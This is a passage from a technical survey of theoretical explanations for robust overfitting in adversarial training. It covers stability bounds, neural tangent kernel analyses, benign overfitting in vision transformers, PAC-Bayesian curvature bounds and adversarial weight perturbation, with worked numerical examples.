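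Smoothing also allows a guarantee for the last step, as Zhang and colleagues remark for the case where the inner problem is solved exactly. Each step of gradient descent lowers the smooth envelope, so the final weights have the lowest envelope value reached during training.

### The cost of the inner problem

Each outer step requires the solution of a complete min-max problem, and every step of the inner solver needs new adversarial examples. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this takes more computation than ordinary adversarial training. They allow an inner error of β₂, meaning that the penalised loss comes within β₂ of its minimum. This adds a term of order

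ηT√(β₂/μ)

to the distance between the runs. For the 1/√T guarantee, β₂ can be at most of order T^(−3/2). At T = 10,000, that is about 0.000001, whereas plain gradient descent tolerates an attack error of order 0.01.

The usual worst-case guarantee for gradient methods on such an inner problem is an error of about C²μ/N after N steps. With μ = 0.01 and β₂ = 0.000001, this means 10,000 inner steps for each outer step. If each inner step used the full training set, training would take 100 million passes over the data, compared with 10,000 for plain gradient descent, although both bounds have the same order.

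Single-example steps in the inner loop would reduce the total to about 2,000 passes, but the inner solution would then be accurate only on average, and the theorem assumes an error of at most β₂ at every outer step. One pass of SGD already guarantees an excess risk of order 1/√n, so smoothing has no computational advantage if this guarantee is the only aim.

### Beyond two layers

Zhang and colleagues report no experiments, so it is unknown how closely trained two-layer networks follow the bound or whether smoothing improves their test robustness. Repeating the paired-network experiment of Hardt and colleagues with adversarial training at several widths would test the bound directly. In theory, the paired networks should separate less as width increases, but an η√T term could remain at any width. For ordinary training, Richards and Kuzborskij ran a small synthetic experiment with a sigmoid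 network and ten-coordinate inputs, and report that the network's gradients behaved almost like those of a convex loss.

The fixed output layer is important to the proof. If training also changed the output weights aₛ, the second derivatives linking aₛ to wₛ could be as large as C, with no factor of 1/√m, so the curvature would not vanish as the network gets wider. Writing the output weights as bₛ/√m and training bₛ would restore the factor, but the gradient would then depend on the size of the hidden activations and might no longer have a fixed bound.

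The smoothness of the activation also affects the required width, which is proportional to H². The smoothed ReLU with s = 40 stays within 0.017 of ReLU and has H = 10, so it needs 100 times as many hidden units as an activation with H = 1. As the activation approaches ReLU, the required width goes to infinity.

Zhang and colleagues leave deep networks and non-smooth activations to future work. Weak convexity could be useful for deep networks too, because the robust loss inherits it from the ordinary loss whatever the architecture. One would need to show that the ordinary loss has little downward curvature at every permitted input, throughout the region the weights may reach during training. *Minimax-Optimal Generalization Bounds for Smooth Deep Neural Networks* (2026) contains related estimates for gradient descent, which bound, layer by layer, how much a change in the weights alters the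 slopes of the activations.

Stability results for other forms of adversarial training have appeared since 2024, but they rely on stronger assumptions about the loss. *Adversarial Training for Graph Convolutional Networks* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2025) proves a uniform stability bound for multi-layer networks that classify the nodes of a graph. The bound covers attacks on both the nodes and the links between them, but assumes a smooth loss. The bound of Hosseini and colleagues assumes a convex loss.

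Stability is still difficult to prove for deep networks, even without an attack. *Sufficient Conditions for Stability of Minimum-Norm Interpolating Deep ReLU Networks* (2026) describes success so far as limited. It studies the networks with the smallest weights that fit the training data exactly, and looks for structural conditions in the early layers that would make them stable. *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression* (2026) calls the theory of early stopping for robust generalisation incomplete. Its numerical results suggest that gradient descent may need to stop considerably earlier for robustness than for the lowest ordinary test error.

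## Other analyses of how training length affects robustness (2021–2026)

Some explanations of robust overfitting identify the network that training approaches if it runs long enough, and work out how that network performs under attack. These analyses need strong assumptions about the data or the network, but some of them give an exact test error or a whole training trajectory. Stability analysis, which compares training runs on neighbouring datasets, gives only an upper bound on the generalisation gap.

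### Interpolation without label noise

A model interpolates its training data when it fits every example exactly. Donhauser, Ţifrea and colleagues (2021), in *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise*, showed that interpolation can cause robust overfitting in linear models even when every label is correct, and not only when some labels are wrong, as in the label-noise account.

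In their regression model, each input has d independent Gaussian coordinates and its label is exactly ⟨w⋆, x⟩, where w⋆ has length 1. There are more coordinates than examples, so many weight vectors fit the data perfectly, and gradient descent started at zero converges to the shortest of them. The attacker may move the input by up to ε in Euclidean length, but only at right angles to w⋆, so the correct label never changes.

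The learned weights can be wrong in two ways. They can fall short of w⋆ along its own direction by an amount a, and they can have a spurious part of length s at right angles to it. Without an attack, the prediction error is Gaussian with variance a² + s². The attack increases its absolute size by εs, so the average squared error under attack is

a² + s² + ε²s² + 2εs·√(2(a² + s²)/π).

The attacker can exploit only the spurious part. A ridge penalty, λ times the squared length of the weights, reduces s but increases a. The table gives the theorem's results for twice as many coordinates as examples and ε = 0.4.

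| Penalty λ | Shortfall a | Spurious length s | Standard risk | Robust risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (interpolation) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| 0.2 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.78 | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.82 |

Interpolation gives the lowest standard risk, but a moderate penalty gives the lowest robust risk. The penalty's advantage is small here. With eight times as many coordinates as examples, the best penalty lowers the robust risk from 1.09 at interpolation to just under 1.00. But all-zero weights already have a robust risk of 1, so in that case the penalty helps mainly by shrinking the model's predictions almost to zero.

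The result is relevant to training time because stopping early has nearly the same effect as a ridge penalty. In a direction where the training inputs have variance v, ridge regression with penalty λ recovers a fraction v/(v + λ) of the true weight, and gradient descent recovers a fraction 1 − e^(−vt) after a suitably scaled time t. Both methods recover the weights in high-variance directions first, though the fractions differ.

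Donhauser and colleagues' regression theorem covers training on clean inputs, not adversarial training. The usual Euclidean attack would prevent a regression model from interpolating, and training on perturbations orthogonal to w⋆ would reveal w⋆. For classification, they use adversarial training. With enough coordinates, logistic regression can classify every attacked training example correctly, and they prove that a positive ridge penalty still lowers the robust risk in that case. In a simulation with 1,000 examples, 8,000 coordinates and an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1, early stopping lowered both the robust and the standard risk. Early stopping also helped shallow networks trained to distinguish ones from threes on a cleaned version of MNIST.

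Robust overfitting can therefore occur without label noise, although label noise may make it worse. These results concern only the interpolating solution that gradient descent finds. They do not rule out more robust interpolating models, a limitation that *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression* notes in earlier work on interpolation.

### Very wide networks and the neural tangent kernel

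Linear models can also describe networks, if the networks are wide enough. During ordinary training, the weights of a very wide network move so little that its output is almost linear in them:

f(x; w) ≈ f(x; w₀) + ⟨∇f(x; w₀), w − w₀⟩.

The neural tangent kernel Θ(x, x′) is the inner product of the weight gradients at x and x′. It measures how much a training step on x′ changes the output at x. As the width goes to infinity, the kernel stops changing during training, so one can write down the network's output at any time.

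Fu and Wang (2023), in *Theoretical Analysis of Robust Overfitting for Wide DNNs*, extend this to adversarial training of fully connected networks of any depth. A perturbation ball is awkward to handle in continuous time, so their attack follows the input gradient for a fixed time, with a strength chosen for each example. Under the squared loss, this attack multiplies the error on example i by e^(cᵢ), where cᵢ grows with the strength of the attack and the sensitivity of the output to the input.

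Let X stand for all the training inputs and y for their labels. The output of the linearised network at time t is then

f_t(x) = f₀(x) − Θ(x, X) Θ(X, X)⁻¹ ( I − e^(−Θ(X, X) Ξ(t)) ) ( f₀(X) − y ).

At infinite width, Ξ(t) is a diagonal matrix whose i-th diagonal entry is the integral of e^(cᵢ) from time 0 to t. Ordinary training has the same formula with t in every diagonal entry. The attack therefore acts only by giving each example its own effective training time, which increases faster for examples that are easier to attack.

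For example, suppose two training examples have no influence on each other, each has a kernel value of 1, and their attack factors are 1 and 3. At time 1, ordinary training has removed 63% of the initial error on both, while adversarial training has removed 63% on the first and 95% on the second. By time 5, adversarial training has removed 99.3% on the first and nearly 100% on the second. In the limit both errors vanish, as in ordinary training.

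Fu and Wang call this convergence to the ordinarily trained network "AT degeneration" and consider it the main cause of robust overfitting. On this account, early stopping works because it ends training while the differences in Ξ(t) still affect the output.

The same formula also raises a difficulty at finite training times. If the attack factor is the same for every example, adversarial training passes through the same networks as ordinary training, only faster, so any robustness gained from the attack must come from differences in this factor between examples. In practice, robust networks also learn from the altered pixels, but the linearised model omits this because it computes every weight gradient at the clean input.

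The proof that a wide network follows its linearised version covers any fixed length of training as the width grows, but the loss of robustness occurs as the length of training grows. For a given finite network, the approximation may therefore fail before the loss of robustness appears. The convergence argument also requires perturbations small enough to keep a certain matrix positive definite.

Fu and Wang built an algorithm called Adv-NTK to test whether Ξ can make a network robust. It constructs an infinite-width network from 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, then chooses the diagonal entries of Ξ to lower the loss on 2,000 attacked validation images. The table shows robust test accuracy under ℓ∞ PGD attacks for fully connected and convolutional networks with five hidden layers. The other two methods used all 12,000 images.

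| Network | Radius | Finite network, adversarial training | Infinite width, ordinary training | Adv-NTK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 4/255 | 28.7% | 16.2% | 29.0% |
| Fully connected | 8/255 | 21.1% | 4.7% | 21.9% |
| Convolutional | 4/255 | 20.1% | 8.0% | 30.5% |
| Convolutional | 8/255 | 11.1% | 1.7% | 23.5% |

A suitable Ξ clearly makes the infinite-width network more robust. However, in Adv-NTK the matrix is fitted freely using attacked validation images, so the gain does not show that adversarial training produces such a matrix before reaching the limit. The finite networks are also a weak comparison, because adversarial training of the fully connected networks gave only chance-level accuracy (10%) at depths of eight and ten.

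According to Fu and Wang, a 2022 proof by Wang and others shows that a two-layer network with a fixed output layer is vulnerable to attack if its weights stay close to their starting values. The kernel description relies on the weights changing this little, so where it holds, no stopping time would make such a network robust. Fu and Wang object that the proof requires every input to lie on the unit sphere, which they consider unrealistic.

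The proof is also relevant to the two-layer stability bound of Zhang, Wang and Arora, which relies on a robust network existing near the starting weights. But their bound allows the weights to move further than kernel analyses do, so the two results may be compatible.

### Learning the signal but memorising the attacked examples

Li and Li (2025), in *On the Clean Generalization and Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, try to explain why adversarially trained networks still do well on clean test images but much worse on attacked ones. They study a small convolutional network that develops new features during training, a process kernel models cannot describe.

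They first show that a classifier needs few extra parameters to be accurate on clean test images and robust on every training image while remaining fragile on new images. One can start with an accurate but fragile classifier and change its answers only inside the perturbation ball around each training image, so that it always gives the correct label there. With n training examples and d input coordinates, this change needs only about nd extra parameters, up to logarithmic factors. In the worst case, a classifier that is robust on new images needs a number of parameters exponential in d.

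This does not show that training finds the memorising classifier. To study training, Li and Li divide each input into patches. One patch contains the signal, a fixed direction multiplied by the label (+1 or −1) and a strength α. The others contain Gaussian noise at right angles to the signal. The network applies the same filters to every patch, raises the responses to a power q and adds them up. During training, the attacker can change only the signal patch and only along the signal direction. The attack radius ε is slightly smaller than α.

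The power q makes the attack very effective. With q = 3, α = 10 and ε = 9, the attack shortens the signal from 10 to 1, and the signal's contribution to the score falls by a factor of 1,000. Training then goes through three phases:

1. The filters align with the signal until it contributes enough to classify clean inputs.
2. This alignment almost stops, because the attacked inputs contain too little signal to drive it further.
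3. The filters align with the noise patches of individual training examples, until the network classifies the attacked training examples correctly from their noise.

The noise in a new example is independent of the noise in the training set. At the end of training, clean test error and robust training error are both close to zero, but robust test error is at least about one half.

For q = 3, the orders of magnitude in the proof imply that, ignoring constants, memorisation takes n(α/ν)³ times as long as learning the signal, where n is the number of examples and ν is the typical length of a noise patch. With 20 examples and signal and noise patches of equal length, memorisation takes roughly 20 times as long.

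The theory does not imply that stopping in between would preserve the network's robustness, because at that point the network has none on new examples. It has learned only enough signal to classify clean inputs, so attacks would still defeat it. Memorisation then increases robust training accuracy. Fu and Wang likewise object that this line of work does not explain why networks lose robustness they have already acquired.

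Another problem with the synthetic experiment is that its attack was strong enough to make a poor robust test result unavoidable. With α = 10 and ε = 10, the network reached 100% robust training accuracy, 98.5% clean test accuracy and 17.5% robust test accuracy. But an attack with ε = α can erase the signal completely. Two inputs with the same noise and opposite labels can then become identical, so no classifier can have robust test accuracy above 50%. The theorem avoids this problem by keeping ε below α.

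In their image experiments, Li and Li varied the number of parameters by training 34-layer Wide ResNets of different widths on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs. As the width factor rose from 1 to 10, robust training accuracy increased from 64.2% to 99.6%. The generalisation gap remained large at the widths where networks began to fit the training set, then narrowed gradually for wider networks. These results are consistent with the claim that memorising attacked images takes extra capacity, but they do not identify the noise that the networks memorised.

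### When near-zero robust loss does no harm

Benign overfitting means that a model fits its training data almost perfectly and still does well on new data. Several papers prove that this can happen under adversarial attack. According to *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026), Chen and others proved the first such result in 2023, for linear classifiers with data from two overlapping clusters and moderate perturbations. Wang, Zhang and Arora then extended this to two-layer networks, again under assumptions about the data distribution. They obtained a nearly optimal robust test error for both smooth and non-smooth activations.

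Zhang and colleagues extend the list to a simplified vision transformer, a network that divides an image into patches and uses an attention layer to decide how much weight each patch receives. Their data also have one signal patch per image and Gaussian noise in the others. The signal is one of two vectors of equal length, at right angles to each other, one for each class. Two quantities decide the outcome: the attack radius ε per patch, and the signal-to-noise ratio

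SNR = ‖signal‖ / (σ√d),

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise in each coordinate and d is now the number of coordinates in a patch. The theorem has two cases, stated here without constant factors.

| | Small perturbations | Moderate perturbations |
|---|---|---|
| Attack radius | up to ‖signal‖ / log(attention width) | above that, up to order ‖signal‖ |
| Condition on the data | n·SNR² at least 1 | n·SNR² at least 1 / (target training loss) |
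| Attention layer | learns almost as in clean training | stays nearly uniform, so the network acts as a linear model |

With 50,000 examples and a target training loss of 0.01, the SNR must be at least about 0.0045 in the first case and 0.045 in the second. A signal this weak is enough because the same two vectors recur throughout the training set, while the noise differs from image to image.

In both cases, the robust training loss reaches its target and the robust test error is at most

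exp( −C(‖signal‖ − ε)²/σ² ),

for some constant C. This depends on how much of the signal remains after the attack. With C = 1 and a signal of length 5σ, the bound is about 10⁻¹¹ without an attack and 0.002 if the attack can remove half of the signal. If it can remove 90%, the bound is 0.78 and says little.

The vision-transformer theorem differs from Li and Li's mainly in the attack. In both, the network can find a signal in clean inputs. In Li and Li's setting, the fraction of the signal that survives the attack shrinks towards zero as the dimension grows, and the power q further weakens what remains. The vision-transformer theorem limits ε to some constant multiple of the signal's length, and Zhang and colleagues report harmful overfitting for larger perturbations. This is consistent with results on CIFAR-10, where robust overfitting is more severe at larger radii.

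The outcome also depends on the data. In Donhauser and colleagues' regression problem, each example has a different random input and there are too few examples to determine w⋆, so fitting them exactly leaves a spurious component that the attack can exploit. In the patch models, by contrast, every example of a class contains the same signal vector. Noisy labels can also reverse the outcome. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2024 result by Hao and Zhang in which linear and kernel regression fit non-negligible noise, become very sensitive to their inputs and have a high robust risk.

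The vision-transformer theorem avoids that difficulty because it assumes all labels are correct, so the network can reach a low training loss by learning the signal. This is milder than the usual benign overfitting, where a model also fits wrong labels. The theorem also requires extremely large dimensions. For 50,000 examples, a target loss of 0.01 and an SNR of 1, it needs an attention width of about 10¹³ and about 10²⁷ coordinates per patch, ignoring constants and logarithms.

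The number of training steps in the theorem is inversely proportional to the target loss, so training longer means choosing a smaller target. But the theorem's conditions require larger dimensions as the target shrinks. For a network and dataset of fixed size, the theorem therefore guarantees robustness only up to some training time.

Zhang and colleagues report that experiments on synthetic data, MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet agree with their theory. However, photographs are not divided into a signal patch and noise patches, so one cannot directly measure their SNR to predict whether overfitting will be harmful.

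### A bound for each stage of training

None of these accounts explains why robust test error on CIFAR-10 starts to rise soon after the learning rate drops. Xu and Zhang (2024), in *How Learning Dynamics Drive Adversarially Robust Generalization?*, address this timing directly, in a paper whose conference version appeared in 2026. They analyse SGD with momentum, which updates a running sum of gradients v and then the weights:

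v ← bv + g, w ← w − ηv.

Here g is the gradient on a batch and b, usually 0.9, controls how long old gradients influence the updates. The weights fluctuate because batches are random. Xu and Zhang model the weights as a Gaussian distribution whose mean and spread change during training, and apply a PAC-Bayesian bound to a network drawn from this distribution. The earlier norm-based PAC-Bayesian bounds do not take into account how training reached the final weights.

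At each stage, the expected robust test loss is at most the sum of

- the robust training loss at a reference point near the centre of the cloud,
- bias terms for the distance between the centre and that point,
- half the sum of λᵢσᵢ² over all directions i, where λᵢ is the curvature of the training loss and σᵢ² is the variance of the weights,
- the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the cloud and a fixed Gaussian, divided by a constant that one can choose of order √n,
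- a remainder from the quadratic approximation of the loss, and some constants.

If the learning rate and the loss surface stay the same for long enough, the cloud settles into a steady state. The variance in a direction with curvature λ and gradient noise γ then satisfies

λσ² = ηγ / [ (1 − b)(2 − ηλ/(1 + b)) ].

This steady state exists only if λ is below 2(1 + b)/η. For b = 0.9, the limit is 38 at a learning rate of 0.1, 380 at 0.01 and 3,800 at 0.001. A high learning rate therefore keeps training out of sharply curved regions, and each drop in the rate lets it enter more sharply curved ones. For the period just after a drop, Xu and Zhang derive a step-by-step formula that starts from the old steady state.

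In their explanation of robust overfitting, the cloud contracts when the learning rate drops, and λσ² falls roughly in proportion to η. This fall coincides with the sudden improvement in robust test error. The divergence grows as the cloud contracts, but only logarithmically. As training continues at the lower rate, curvature and gradient noise increase, λσ² rises again, and so does robust test error.

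An earlier analysis, *Enhance Diffusion to Improve Robust Generalization* (2023), also combined a PAC-Bayesian bound with a model of SGD noise, but in continuous time. It concluded that robust generalisation improves with the ratio of learning rate to batch size. In Xu and Zhang's formula, a high learning rate helps by limiting the curvature but hurts by widening the distribution of weights.

### Estimating the terms of the bound

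Xu and Zhang trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 with Rice and colleagues' ℓ∞ radius and 200-epoch schedule, in which the learning rate drops at epochs 100 and 150. Computing all the curvatures is infeasible for a network of this kind, which has about 11 million weights, so Xu and Zhang estimated the 20 largest at each epoch.

1. They attacked 128 random batches of training images with PGD.
2. Starting from a random direction, they repeatedly multiplied it by the matrix of second derivatives. After 30 rounds, the direction lies close to the one with the largest curvature. They then searched for the next direction at right angles to those already found.
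3. They measured how much the batch gradients varied along each of these directions, which gives γ.
4. They put λ, γ and the learning rate into the formulas to obtain σ².

The spread of the weights is thus predicted from the model, not measured over repeated runs. The formulas also assume that curvature and gradient noise have the same principal directions, which Xu and Zhang found to be approximately true.

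In adversarial training, curvature and noise stayed low until the first drop in the learning rate and then rose steadily. Between epochs 100 and 150, the largest curvatures increased about fourfold and the noise about twofold, while robust test error rose. In ordinary training, both also increased after the first drop but fell almost to zero after the second. This difference is perhaps the most useful finding, because the architecture and schedule were the same with and without an attack.

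The steady-state formula shows how much each change contributes. The next table starts from illustrative values of λ = 10 and γ = 1 and applies the measured fourfold and twofold increases.

| Moment | η | λ | γ | λσ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first drop | 0.1 | 10 | 1 | 0.68 |
| Just after it | 0.01 | 10 | 1 | 0.051 |
| Just before the second drop | 0.01 | 40 | 2 | 0.11 |
| Just after it | 0.001 | 40 | 2 | 0.010 |

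The rise from 0.051 to 0.11 comes almost entirely from the noise. The fourfold increase in curvature accounts for only 9%, because λ cancels from the formula unless it is close to the stability limit. Xu and Zhang emphasise curvature more than their formula supports, at least with these values.

After the second drop in this example, λσ² would have to grow elevenfold in the last 50 epochs just to return to its earlier value, yet robust test accuracy declined further in that period. The term may track whether the test error rises or falls within a stage, but not how high the error is in one stage compared with the next.

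It is also doubtful that λσ² is part of the generalisation gap. It enters the bound through the average *training* loss of networks with randomly perturbed weights, and measures how much the perturbation raises that loss. The divergence and the constants are the terms that separate training loss from test loss. Xu and Zhang report that the logarithmic part of the divergence stays roughly constant within each stage, whereas the measured gap widens after the first drop.

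Their main evidence is a resemblance between curves rather than a numerical comparison of the bound with the gap. The plotted terms omit the training loss, the remainder and the constants, and sum over at most 20 directions. The full bound is probably too large to be informative. Even a divergence of 0.01 per weight, with 11 million weights and a divisor of √50,000, would make the divergence term about 490.

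Xu and Zhang also argue that a low robust training loss requires high curvature. For a small Euclidean attack, the robust loss is approximately the ordinary loss plus ε times the length of the input gradient. The second derivative of this approximation with respect to the weights has an extra term, which arises because the worst perturbation changes with the weights. This term is never negative and grows as the input gradient gets shorter. But Xu and Zhang hold the perturbation fixed when they estimate curvature, so their measurements omit it.

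For the ℓ∞ attack in the experiments, the extra term is zero unless some coordinate of the input gradient is exactly zero. The additional curvature is therefore concentrated at the kinks of the robust loss, which a local quadratic approximation cannot describe. The measured rise in curvature is real but needs another explanation.

### Adversarial weight perturbation

If high curvature and noisy gradients contribute to robust overfitting, a method that avoids sharply curved regions should reduce it. Wu, Xia and Wang proposed such a method in 2020, adversarial weight perturbation (AWP). Each training step attacks the weights as well as the images:

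1. Perturb the images with PGD, as usual.
2. Move the weights a short distance in a direction that raises the loss on these images. The limit is a fixed fraction of each layer's norm, for example 1%.
3. Compute the gradient at the moved weights.
4. Return to the original weights and update them with this gradient.

Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) trains a network to lower the largest loss in a small neighbourhood of its current weights. At a minimum with curvature λ, a weight perturbation of length r raises the loss by up to λr²/2. Suppose a sharp minimum has training loss 0 and curvature 40, and a flat one has training loss 0.10 and curvature 10. With r = 0.1, the largest nearby loss is 0.20 for the sharp minimum and 0.15 for the flat one, so the flat minimum is better under AWP. With r = 0.05, the values are 0.05 and 0.11, so the sharp minimum is better.

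This example also shows that AWP can favour flatness too strongly. A larger r favours flatter minima even when their training loss is higher. If the flatter minimum fits the useful features of the images less well, underfitting offsets some of the improvement in generalisation.

Xu and Zhang observed signs of both effects. With a weight-perturbation radius of 0.01, curvature and gradient noise grew much less late in training than under plain adversarial training, and λσ² remained better controlled. But the training loss stayed high and the bias terms in the bound gradually diverged, which they interpret as underfitting from an excessive penalty. They measured robustness using 20 PGD steps for the AWP network and ten for the plain one, so the two sets of curves are not perfectly comparable.

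AWP also improved robust accuracy in Kanai and colleagues' experiments, where every method already used early stopping, so its benefit goes beyond preventing a decline late in training. This result is compatible with Xu and Zhang's account, but it does not prove that curvature causes robust overfitting, because AWP changes the whole training path.

Xu and Zhang suggest penalising curvature less in directions that carry robust features than in other directions. They have not yet built such a method, but it would test their explanation more sharply than AWP does. If their explanation is right, robust training loss should fall below its level under AWP, and robust test error should still not rise late in training.
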